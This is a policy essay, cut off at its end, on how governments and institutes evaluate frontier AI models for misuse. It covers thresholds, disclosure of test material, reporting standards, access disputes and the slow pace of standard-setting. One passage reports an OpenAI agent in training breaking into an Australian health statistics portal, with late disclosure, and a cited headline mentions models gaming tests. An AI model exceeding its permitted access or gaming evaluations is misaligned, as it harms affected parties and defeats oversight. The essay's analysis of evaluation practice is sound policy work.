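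The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If the Commission rejects one company's reasons for calling a risk acceptable, other companies will probably adjust their own limits. Enforcement could gradually produce a common European threshold, even though the code doesn't contain one.

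The United States has chosen a voluntary approach. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models in August 2026, after an executive order of 2 June. The government invites companies to take part but can't compel them. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) describes a 30-day review before release that also covers biological and chemical weapons, and says the order rules out compulsory licensing. Mills's article confuses some dates in the European rules, so its description of the wider review needs confirmation.

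Some American states have made their own rules. California's law on advanced AI, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds and how they use outside assessors. Like the EU's code, it makes companies disclose their thresholds but does not specify what those thresholds should be.

Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it plans to require companies with the most advanced models to allow independent evaluation in order to operate in the country. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* quotes the ministers' joint statement, which promises a new regulator with the power to enforce "significant penalties". The companies would also have to manage serious risks, secure their models, publish their safety frameworks and report incidents quickly. The Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments, according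 to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Australian government has published no draft bill, no starting date and no threshold for deciding which models the law would cover. cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht* expects the bill to reach parliament in early 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked how anyone will know whether the testers are competent. The EU's code includes a list of qualifications meant to address this.

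A parliamentary committee has since suggested how the tests might work. Its final report, as summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), recommends placing evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies. Under the proposal, companies that train their models abroad could meet the same requirements through the network of AI safety institutes. The recommendations don't change the law, but if parliament adopted this one, a test by a foreign institute could count towards a legal duty in Australia. That would go well beyond anything the Network's members have promised each other.

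| Place | Status in December 2026 | Who evaluates | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding law, with a voluntary code as one way to comply | The developer and, in most cases, independent evaluators | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office |
| United States (federal) | Voluntary | A body within NIST, according to Mills | No binding threshold |
| California | Binding law | The developer, which must explain how it uses outsiders | The developer, which must publish it |
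| Australia | Announced, but no bill yet | The Australian AI Safety Institute, under the government's plan | Not yet decided |

### Whether shared science would produce shared thresholds

Governments disagree about thresholds partly because the science is immature. If one government believes that a model would help thousands of beginners and another believes it would help nobody, a good uplift study could change the mind of at least one of them. But the disagreement also has other causes, so better tests alone may not bring governments to the same threshold.

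People can agree on all the measurements and still choose different limits. German and British engineers calculate braking distances the same way, but their countries weigh speed against safety differently. Britain has a general motorway limit of 70 miles per hour, while long stretches of the German motorway have no limit.

A simple calculation shows where such differences enter a decision about an AI model. Let *p* be the chance that releasing the model leads to a severe attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened, *H* the harm from that attack, and *C* the benefit that society loses if the government restricts the model. A government that wants to keep the expected loss as small as possible should restrict the model if:

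p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

Evaluations can help estimate *p*, but not alone, because *p* also depends on how many people want to attack. The threshold is C ÷ H, which depends little on test scores. To calculate it, governments first have to put values on deaths, lost privacy, slower medical research and lost business.

They also have to decide whose losses count. Suppose restricting a model would cost a country $1 billion in lost benefits, and an attack would do $100 billion of harm worldwide, $10 billion of it at home. The government's risk threshold for restricting the model is 1% if it counts everyone's losses and 10% if it counts only its own citizens' losses. At an agreed risk of 2%, it would restrict the model in the first case and release it in the second.

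A company may have a higher threshold still. If withholding the model would lose it $1 billion in sales, but it would have to pay only $5 billion of the damage, releasing the model is in its interest as long as the risk is below 20%. This is a reason not to leave thresholds entirely to developers, even if their tests are good. Legal liability and concern for its reputation may bring a company's threshold closer to society's, but they seldom make the two equal.

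The benefits and harms of AI development can fall in different places, as Australia has seen. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent in training broke into a government health statistics portal. *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company did not alert the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day. This was a control problem rather than misuse, and the Prime Minister called its direct effects minor. But an American company decided how much risk to take with its training, and Australians had no say even though their government's systems were exposed to that risk.

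The formula also assumes that governments treat a small chance of a disaster like a larger chance of a smaller loss, but many don't. The EU's code includes the precautionary principle for cases where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. A government that follows this principle may restrict a model at a lower *p* than the formula suggests, and one that fears falling behind its rivals may accept a higher *p*, without either making a scientific error.

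Governments with different values can still agree on very dangerous and very safe models if they share precise enough evidence. In the example with the two ways of counting losses, both lead to a restriction if the risk is above 10% and to a release if it is below 1%, so the choice between them matters only when the risk is between those figures. The evidence must therefore be precise enough to show that a model's risk lies outside that range. The Hong trial of beginners in a laboratory was too imprecise to show this.

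## Disclosure: what evaluators can tell one another

Evidence about a model can help two governments move toward the same decision only if each can check the other's work. To check a misuse evaluation, they need to read the tasks, the prompts and the transcripts of what the model did. But questions about making weapons, with correct answers, would help someone build a weapon, and an attacker could use a reliable jailbreak. Published questions can also leak into the training data of later models. In February 2026, the Network's members left open what to share.

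Secrecy is also risky, because a company that controls all the evidence can choose what outsiders see. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it.

### Danger, contamination and confidentiality

Evaluators withhold material because it is dangerous, because publishing it would contaminate future tests, or because a company or government wants it kept confidential. Each reason calls for a different remedy.

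| Reason | Example | Who should not see it | When secrecy can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | A working jailbreak, or instructions for making a toxin | Anyone who might use it | When it no longer works, which may be never |
| Contamination | A private set of chemistry questions | Developers, and anyone who might post it online | When evaluators retire the test |
| Commercial confidentiality | Scores of an unreleased model | Competitors | Often on the day of release |
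| State confidentiality | Intelligence about a group that wants a weapon | Anyone without clearance | When the government decides |

The remedies can conflict. An evaluator who finds a jailbreak should tell the developer, who has to fix it. But a private question set should be kept from the developer above all, because the developer could train the next model on the questions, even by accident. A saturated test no longer needs much protection from contamination, since the best models can already answer it, but any toxin recipe in the test is as dangerous as before.

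An evaluator who writes only "withheld for security reasons" tells readers very little. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, would have evaluators state which legal or strategic constraints limited publication and how they deal with unreported tests. The second point matters because a developer could run ten tests, publish the six with reassuring results and withhold the other four as sensitive.

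### The Canadian case for openness

In a post published by ISED in 2026, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible by default. At a minimum, they should state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. The detail should be proportionate to the system's possible impact and risk.

The post then lists three kinds of material to withhold: datasets with dangerous content, findings from adversarial tests that would help attackers, and questions that could leak into training data. Instead of publishing a dangerous dataset, evaluators can describe how they built and checked it and include invented examples. The public gets enough detail to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments get more under suitable controls, and developers get the details of any weakness they need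 to repair.

To limit contamination, ISED proposes publishing only part of a benchmark and using the rest as a control. Suppose evaluators publish a random half of a 200-question test, and a later model gets 80% of the published questions right but only 60% of the hidden ones. The margin of error on that gap is about 12 percentage points, so chance probably doesn't explain it, and the model has probably seen the published half. If the evaluators had hidden only 20 questions, the margin would be about 22 points, and the same gap could be due to chance.

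The control can fail if a developer uses the published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. The model would then improve on both halves, and the gap would shrink even though the developer had in effect trained it for the test. The post therefore concludes that evaluators must withhold a large share of the questions to reduce contamination substantially. The size of that share is still under debate.

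This is sensible advice, but it leaves the hardest decisions to each institute. The post would allow evaluators to share dangerous datasets with carefully vetted recipients who have a "need to know", without specifying who does the vetting. A foreign institute that only wants to check a result arguably needs to know the questions, but a security agency might disagree. So two institutes could both follow the post and share very different amounts of data.

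### What Britain and the United States should share

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) focuses on the two institutes that had the most to share because leading AI companies were based in their countries. Thurnherr sorts information by whether it includes sensitive material or company secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. Broadly, Thurnherr recommends that the institutes share information that raises neither concern and withhold information that clearly raises one.

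| Category | Examples | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share with all members by default |
| "Gray area" | Detailed evaluation methods, risk forecasts, test results once the model is on the market | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets | Do not share with the whole group for now, but perhaps with individual allies |

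Thurnherr expects disclosure between evaluators to increase trust, reduce duplicated work, and lower the risk that developers move to whichever country has the weakest standards. The main risks are leaks and the loss of companies' cooperation. If a company learns that its secrets have reached nine other governments, it may stop giving information to its own institute unless a law compels it. The risk of losing cooperation is smaller for the EU AI Office, which can demand access, than for institutes that depend on companies' goodwill.

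Sharing can also make errors harder to find. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture", in which institutes avoid duplication so thoroughly that nobody checks anyone else's work. If ten institutes use the same chemistry test with the same wrong answer key, their matching results are no better evidence than a single result.

Most of the information another government would need to check a misuse evaluation falls into the gray area, where the proposal gives the least guidance. This area includes detailed methods because they could help attackers if leaked. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are too broad and that later work should divide them. An institute could, for example, tell its partners that a model exceeded a threshold without giving them the prompts.

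The proposal would also keep results from most members before a model's release, when a government needs them to decide whether to allow the model. Results that arrive afterwards can still help a government decide whether to demand stronger safeguards, but they are of little use if the model is open.

The Canadian post allows for more sharing within the Network, listing members' institutes among the bodies to which evaluators could securely send documented jailbreaks. The difference may be partly because an institute in a country with few leading developers would receive more sensitive information than it gave.

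### A standard for reporting chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* addresses a narrower problem, which is what a developer must put in its public report for outsiders to judge a test. Researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and elsewhere wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat model behind the test, the scores that would indicate or rule out a dangerous ability, and a sample question with an answer
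- the number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed
- the exact model version, the safeguards in place, and the prompts, tools and computing budget
- the scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
- how human experts did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison
- the developer's conclusion about risk, what evidence would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any serious disagreements

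For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and one point for meeting a fuller version. Graders count only what appears in the report, so a developer gets no credit for expert scores that readers would have to look up in another paper. Under the standard, a report is insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully meets every criterion that applies.

Developers can keep sensitive details out of the report without losing marks. They can black out a pathogen's name and the steps of a method in a sample question, as long as readers can still see how difficult the task is. They can also show the full details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and publish a statement of what that party confirmed. For example, a developer that doesn't want to publish its jailbreaks could ask UK AISI to confirm that the testers made a serious effort to get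 past the filters.

Readers then have to trust the independent party instead of the company. That is an improvement only if the party is free to criticise the company, and an institute that needs the company's permission to test its next model may hesitate to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies' external reviewers were not truly independent. Readers could rely more on a confirmation if it listed what the independent party had read, how long it had spent, and on what terms it had access.

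*STREAM (ChemBio)* grades only how well developers report their evaluations. A developer could write ten irrelevant questions, describe them honestly and get full marks, because readers could see from the report that the test was poor. A high grade therefore doesn't mean that the model is safe or that the evaluation was good.

The first version of the standard also covers only benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* estimates that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Even with full compliance, more than half of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations would fall outside the standard.

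### How three company reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They counted 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Sixteen of the 23 were each met at least partially by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully. No report met any of the remaining seven, even partially.

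Individual tests did worse than this combined record. The best-reported test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partially, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23. No test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

Some omissions changed what readers could conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test with one correct answer per question, which suggests no progress. When the test's designers later ran their harder version, in which a model must pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI was hardly concealing anything, since it had stated which format it used and the designers had not yet published their recommended method. But readers had no warning that the easier format might fail to show a difference between the models.

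The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. That result is much more alarming than a modest improvement on last year's model, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. Companies could have withheld the questions because publishing them would be dangerous or contaminate the test, and the prompts because they are commercial secrets. These reasons don't explain the missing statement very well, since a company can say "we would have raised the risk level if the model had beaten experts on two of these tests" without helping an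 attacker. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have left it out because they prefer to weigh all the evidence together instead of fixing a rule in advance.

These grades are a poor guide to current practice. The reports date from spring 2025, before the standard existed, and no grading of later reports appears to have been published. The three graders also helped write the standard, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so most other developers would probably have done worse. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten chemical and biological evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and none for R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

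### One evaluation at three levels

Suppose an institute writes 200 private questions to test whether a model can solve problems in laboratory work that an attacker might face. The model gets 71% right and human specialists get 58%. The institute had decided beforehand that a score above the specialists' would lead to an uplift study. It could report this at three levels:

| Reader | What the reader gets | What the reader can verify | What the reader must take on trust |
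|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Purpose, scores, settings, the rule for further testing, one harmless sample question, and a list of what is missing and why | Whether the conclusion follows from the scores and the rule | The questions, the grading and the elicitation |
| A trusted partner institute | All of this, plus most questions, the prompts, the marking guide and the transcripts | Whether the grading was right and the elicitation serious; with access to the model, whether the score can be repeated | Why the institute chose these problems |
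| A reader with security clearance | All of this, plus the most dangerous questions and intelligence on real attackers | Whether the test covers the steps at which attackers are stuck | Whether the intelligence is correct |

From this, a member of the public can work out that the model's lead over the specialists is probably real if the specialists' average is reliable, because a score of 71% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about six percentage points. They can also check that the institute followed its own rule and started an uplift study.

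The partner might regrade 50 randomly chosen answers and find five that the institute had wrongly marked as correct. If the rest of the test has the same error rate, the model's true score is about 61%, which is no longer clearly better than the specialists'. Evaluators with access only to the public level of disclosure could not have found this mistake.

The cleared reader might know that a particular group is stuck on one step, which only 30 of the 200 questions cover. If the model got 12 of those right, it scored 40% on that step, and its overall score overstates how much it would help that group.

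Readers at different levels also need some assurance that they are judging the same test. *Evaluation Cards* mentions cryptographic commitments for cases where evaluators can't release everything. The institute can run its question file through a program that produces a short code, called a hash, and publish the code before the test. Changing one letter of the file would change the code, so a partner who receives the file later can recompute the code and confirm that nobody replaced the difficult questions after seeing the results. The code reveals nothing useful about a long file of questions, but it can't show that the questions were any good. Partners would also need a complete list of the codes, because an institute could prepare several files, publish a code for each and later reveal only the file that suited it.

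### Who sees less

Few institutes, even in rich countries, can rely on getting the middle level of access. UK AISI did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, though similar American organisations did. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would withhold new models from the institute.

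The British institute kept some access. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and a minister later said that it was testing the latest generation of models. But the episode shows that voluntary access is fragile. Governments can also block access. In June, the United States temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, which barred foreign users, according to IT Pro.

This weakens the 2025 proposal's assumption that Britain would have privileged information to share. Thurnherr had warned that this advantage might not last. An institute without access to the model can still regrade another country's transcripts, but it can't repeat the test or try a better prompt.

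Countries outside the Network mostly see only the public level. China is the most important of them, because its companies make some of the strongest open models. A British or Japanese institute can download a Chinese open model and test it without asking anyone, but a Chinese institute has no comparable way to examine a closed American model with its filters removed. Western readers, however, have often had little information about what Chinese developers tested themselves. This had begun to change by December 2025, when the Future of Life Institute noted that the Chinese company Z.ai had shared more about how it assesses risk.

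Scientists from both sides do meet. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists researchers from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei among the participants, along with a member of Japan's institute. Singapore organised the underlying conference in May 2026 to discuss AI safety research. Such meetings are suitable for sharing evaluation standards and research questions, which Thurnherr would share by default within the Network. Governments are much less likely to exchange weapons questions or jailbreaks there, because each may regard the other as a possible attacker.

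Membership in the Network doesn't give a small institute's staff security clearance in another country or a copy of an unreleased model. Staff in Kenya, which is a member, could still take part by writing 50 questions in Swahili and sending them to an institute that has the model, which would run them and return the scores. To check that the partner ran the test properly, the Kenyan team could ask it to run the same questions on an open model, then repeat that run at home. If the open-model scores match, the team has some reason to believe the scores for the closed one.

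## Whether rapid change is what prevents agreement

Governments have not agreed on what evaluators should disclose, who gets access to new models, or most of the tests for misuse. A common explanation is that AI changes too fast for anyone to agree on how to evaluate it. The argument has three premises:

1. Best practice should rest on methods that evaluators have shown to work.
2. Methods and threat models for misuse change faster than international bodies can agree.
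3. Consensus requires the parties to accept the same methods.

If all three are true, any consensus will be either out of date or confined to general principles. Some evidence supports this. The token limit that seemed generous in July 2025 was too low for stronger models by March 2026, and within about half a year UK AISI's main hacking tests could no longer distinguish between the best models. But even if rapid change makes agreements outdated or vague, that doesn't explain why governments have reached no agreement at all on some questions.

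### Procedures can outlast methods

Best practice can be based on procedures as well as methods. An example of a method is a particular set of hacking tasks with a set token limit. Evaluators follow a procedure to choose a method, check it and record what they did, and the procedure can remain sound after the method is out of date.

For example, the final score should exclude any questions evaluators used for tuning, whether the model is weak or strong. The rule that evaluators should state the objective before a test is just as durable, since it stops them from choosing a purpose afterwards to suit the result.

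Logs are useful because methods change. The testers of July 2025 had logged token counts, so they could learn the scores at smaller budgets without running their tests again. An institute with full logs can also rescore old runs if it later adopts a different rule for cheating.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends checking automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample of answers. An institute could replace its automated grader every few months and still use the same check.

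Procedures can fail too, though more slowly. Comparison with human judgement works only while people can tell whether an answer is right, which gets harder as models take on longer and more specialised tasks. An institute that follows every procedure but uses a saturated test will produce a carefully documented result that can't be used to determine which of the best models is more dangerous. The premise about proven methods therefore holds for the choice of tests, but leaves out much of what evaluators can usefully agree on.

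### How long agreement takes

The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published their guidance about seven months later, on 24 July 2026, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the Australian government's page on the document. The process was somewhat slower than those dates make it look, because the members had been working together since November 2024 and could build on an American draft.

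Formal standards take longer. ISO plans its projects to take 18, 24 or 36 months from proposal approval to publication. In an older ISO planner, three years is the default and the times for each stage are maximums. Agreement takes time because, according to the same planner, two-thirds of the committee's participating members must vote for the text and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it.

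European standards can take longer still. *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (CEN-CENELEC, March 2026) gives an average of 6.1 years for a harmonised standard, which companies can use to show that they comply with EU law. The period runs from the European Commission's request to the standard's listing in the EU's official journal. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, published the figure after a European Parliament debate in which speakers put the average at eight years.

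The table compares these periods with progress in AI. According to UK AISI, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete has been doubling every 4.7 months. The last column shows how much longer those tasks would become over each period if that rate continued.

| Process | Duration | Growth in task length at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Network guidance, from the San Diego meeting to publication | About 7 months | About 3-fold |
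| ISO standard, fastest track | 18 months | About 14-fold |
| European standard without a legal role, drafting only | 2.6 years | About 100-fold |
| ISO standard, slowest of the three current tracks | 36 months | About 200-fold |
| European harmonised standard, from request to listing | 6.1 years | Too long for a sensible estimate |

The larger figures are unreliable because the trend may not last three years. But even with much slower growth, AI models would solve nearly all of a set of hacking tasks before a three-year process ended.

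New models also appear faster than guidance. Companies released four leading models during the eight-week laboratory trial of summer 2025. While the Network was preparing its guidance, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity and declared one Critical about seven months later, which is as long as the Network took to produce a document on automated tests.

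The premise about speed is therefore true of formal standards that name particular tests, but it is less convincing as a general claim because much of the delay comes from how the standards bodies work. CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity* breaks the European process into phases. The Commission takes 1.7 years on average to prepare and adopt its request, and the committees can't start drafting until then. Drafting takes 3.1 years if the standard originates in Europe and 4.4 if it builds on an international one. Submission and publication take another 1.2 years.

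Standards without a legal role take only 2.6 years to draft if they originate in Europe and 2.7 if they build on international work, so starting from an international text seems to add little time by itself. CEN-CENELEC attributes the longer times for harmonised standards mainly to the additional checks that their legal role requires. But harmonised standards may also cover harder subjects, and CEN-CENELEC has an interest in attributing delays to the Commission. Still, the comparison suggests that voluntary guidance can avoid some of the delay.

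Standards bodies can also choose to work faster. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up their standards for the EU's AI law (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They cut the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the responsible committee warned that this could undermine consensus. A body can save time by consulting fewer people, but the people it leaves out have less reason to accept the result.

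### Accepting a result without sharing a method

Many countries accept each other's driving licences even though their driving tests differ. Governments could similarly accept each other's evaluation reports without using the same tests, as long as the reports contain enough detail to judge the work.

People from competing countries and companies have already agreed on much of that detail. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of the British and South Korean institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluation reports document the system version, test environment, task, elicitation procedure, success criteria and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk. The document is a scientific consensus, not a policy, so it does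 not bind the contributors' employers. But it shows that people can agree on what a report should contain while still using different tests.

A government needs to know more about how a test was run when the model fails than when it succeeds. If a British team shows that a model can break into a well-defended practice network, a Japanese team can accept the result even if it would have used other tools, provided the transcripts rule out cheating. If the British team reports that the model failed, the Japanese team also has to know whether the British team tried hard enough to get the model to succeed.

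Two governments can sometimes agree on how to use evidence without agreeing on how to produce it. They could accept each other's documented successes from any method, but accept failures only if the testers made an agreed minimum effort. Rapid change would still complicate the use of reassuring results, because the governments would have to update that minimum as models improve. They would also need a common test if they wanted a common numerical threshold.

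### What other explanations predict

Rapid change has at least four rivals as an explanation for the lack of agreement. They predict different patterns.

| Explanation | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|
| Rapid change | Members settle questions that change slowly, and questions about the newest models stay open |
| National interest | Members agree where nobody loses an advantage, and access to models depends on political decisions |
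| Companies' interests | Evaluators settle what they can do alone, and questions of time, access and disclosure stay open |
| Lack of staff and money | Members do the cheapest work first, and better-funded institutes get further |
| Weak incentives | People agree on what to do and then don't do it |

The Network's July guidance on benchmarks fits nearly all of these explanations, so it is poor evidence for any one of them. Benchmarks are cheap, and they are older and better understood than agent tasks. They reveal few national secrets, and evaluators can often run them without special help from a company. The Network itself calls AI evaluation "rapidly evolving", but it says it chose benchmarks because new evaluators are likely to run them first.

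### National interest

The best evidence that national interest hinders agreement is the dispute over British access to American models. In September 2026, the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A British official confirmed the request. The US government then reversed its decision, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which cites the Telegraph of 11 October.

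Testing methods can hardly have changed enough in those few weeks to explain both decisions. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited talks between ministers and technology executives for the reversal. He also acknowledged that a country relying on another's technology can't count on such an arrangement lasting, according to Bloomberg's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

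The dispute was about access to the model, not about how to test it. Two institutes can agree on a method when only one has access, but the other can't take part in a joint test.

The two governments also disagree about how much international agreement they want, and they would still disagree if AI stopped improving. In September, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "single set of global principles and standards", while President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", Bloomberg reports.

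National interest can also encourage agreement. NIST said in February 2026 that the American centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, and for approaches that reflect the best measurement science. It added that the members' consensus reflects many of the centre's own efforts. A government that wants its country's AI to sell abroad has good reason to want other countries to adopt its test methods. We would therefore expect agreement on American drafts in particular, and the Network's guidance did build on one.

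The removal of the word "safety" from names is weaker evidence. The American institute and the Network both dropped it in 2025, and NIST dropped it from the name of its AI consortium in 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the consortium's change as part of a continuing shift under President Trump. The consortium, which has about 280 members, will now promote the use of American AI, but NIST is also restarting its group on chemical and biological security, which is directly relevant to misuse. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security", which arguably describes work on misuse better. The new names show that governments want to talk about innovation and security, but they are little help in predicting whether governments will agree on tests.

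### Companies' control over evaluators

Evaluators who test a model before its release usually need the developer's permission. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this gives developers "all the bargaining power".

The clearest example is how long evaluators get to test a model. Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It says that evaluators often need at least 20 business days, the same figure as in the EU's code of practice. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, five business days. SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment.

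A lack of consensus does not easily explain this case, since independent evaluators and the EU had arrived at the same figure and the test was still much shorter. The case is not unusual, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities. He told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

Depending on AI companies could also affect what evaluators are willing to demand. METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies because it works with their unreleased models and gets free access to their products. It takes no other payment from them and controls its own research methods. The consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will evaluate Anthropic's work from inside the company, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. These conflicts of interest don't prove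 that anyone softened a finding. Many of NPR's interviewees would also gain from rules that gave evaluators more access.

Companies have commercial reasons to support common evaluation methods, which spare them repeated tests, but also to resist common rules on access, time and disclosure. AEF-1 fits this pattern, since evaluators could agree on the conditions they need but couldn't make OpenAI provide them.

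### Staff, money and incentives

Few people can do this work. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, said that people with the necessary expertise have often had contact with the companies during their careers. A strict independence rule would therefore make the shortage worse.

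A lack of money helps explain why the Network started with automated tests and why small institutes can't repeat expensive tests. It explains the lack of agreement on disclosure less well, because listing what every report should contain costs little compared with an uplift study, and the Network's members include UK AISI, the best-funded government body of its kind. Still, the people who would negotiate such a list may also have to test the next model, which would leave them less time to negotiate.

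Weak incentives are a different problem because they can stop people from using methods they already have. Bengio and colleagues write that many recent AI incidents "have been preventable with existing methods". They conclude that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

Their clearest case is child safety. They consider the science of preventing child sexual abuse imagery comparatively mature, and see the main problems as standardisation, adoption, and safeguards that users can easily remove. If immature methods were the only problem, developers and governments should have made much more progress here than on cyberattacks or biological weapons. Yet according to the same report, incidents have greatly increased.

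Rapid change contributed even to this problem. Bengio and colleagues attribute the increase partly to open models that made realistic fake video widely available, and partly to companies without effective safeguards. Their statement about preventable incidents also concerns stopping harm rather than measuring risk. They still call for uplift studies and practical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and for harder tests for cyber misuse. Better incentives alone would not produce those studies, thresholds and tests.

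### Slow-moving questions as a test

If rapid change were the only obstacle, the Network's members should already have settled the questions that change slowly, such as what evaluators should disclose. ISED's list of what evaluators should always report includes a test's purpose, its limits and any conflict of interest. None of these depends on the latest model, yet the list is one institute's advice rather than an agreed rule.

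The members agreed in February 2026 that evaluators should explain their methods, which settles part of the question. What evaluators should withhold changes somewhat, because a jailbreak becomes more dangerous as the model behind it becomes more capable. But that change doesn't explain why there is no common rule on conflicts of interest.

The EU's AI standards suggest that standards can be years late for reasons other than rapid technical change. CEN and CENELEC set up their AI committee in June 2021, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* still describes standards on risk management, data quality and human oversight as in development. These subjects depend less on the newest models than misuse tests do. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes disputes over working methods, participation rules and governance. Elsewhere, Smith also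 blames limited resources, a complex task, the need to build consensus in an unusually large committee, and legal requirements that no existing standard covered.

The Network may also simply not have had time to get to disclosure. It was only two years old in November 2026, and an ordinary European standard takes more than two and a half years to draft even when it has no legal role. This possibility weakens both the missing disclosure rule as evidence against the argument from rapid change and the missing guidance on agents as evidence for it.

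The evidence suggests that rapid change is only part of what prevents agreement. It is probably the main reason an agreement on specific cyber tests or token limits would not last, because these would have gone out of date even among governments that fully trusted each other. It explains the dispute over British access and the lack of a rule on conflicts of interest much less well. A pause in AI progress would not produce a common threshold either, since governments would still differ over how much risk to accept.

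In some cases, the effects of rapid change can't be separated from those of company and government decisions. SecureBio had four days partly because OpenAI set the schedule, and perhaps also because OpenAI was rushing to release its model before competitors got ahead. A slower industry or a law requiring 20 days might have given SecureBio more time. More capable models can also make governments more protective. The US government wanted to check that American models were secure before sharing them with Britain, and that concern grows as models become more capable. Such political decisions are partly a result of rapid change, even though the governments could have decided differently.

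The Network's next documents should provide better evidence. Methods for testing agents change quickly, while most disclosure rules don't have to. If the members publish detailed guidance on testing agents but leave disclosure rules unresolved, rapid change was probably not the main obstacle. If they agree on disclosure rules but can't agree on more than general advice for testing agents, the case that rapid change prevents agreement will be much stronger.

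## What shared guidance can and cannot achieve

Token limits and named tests go out of date within months, while rules about keeping logs or holding back questions last for years. Guidance writers therefore need a way to update the parts that age quickly without renegotiating the rest. Governments and researchers have proposed at least seven ways to do this and tried most of them in some form.

### Version numbers and review dates

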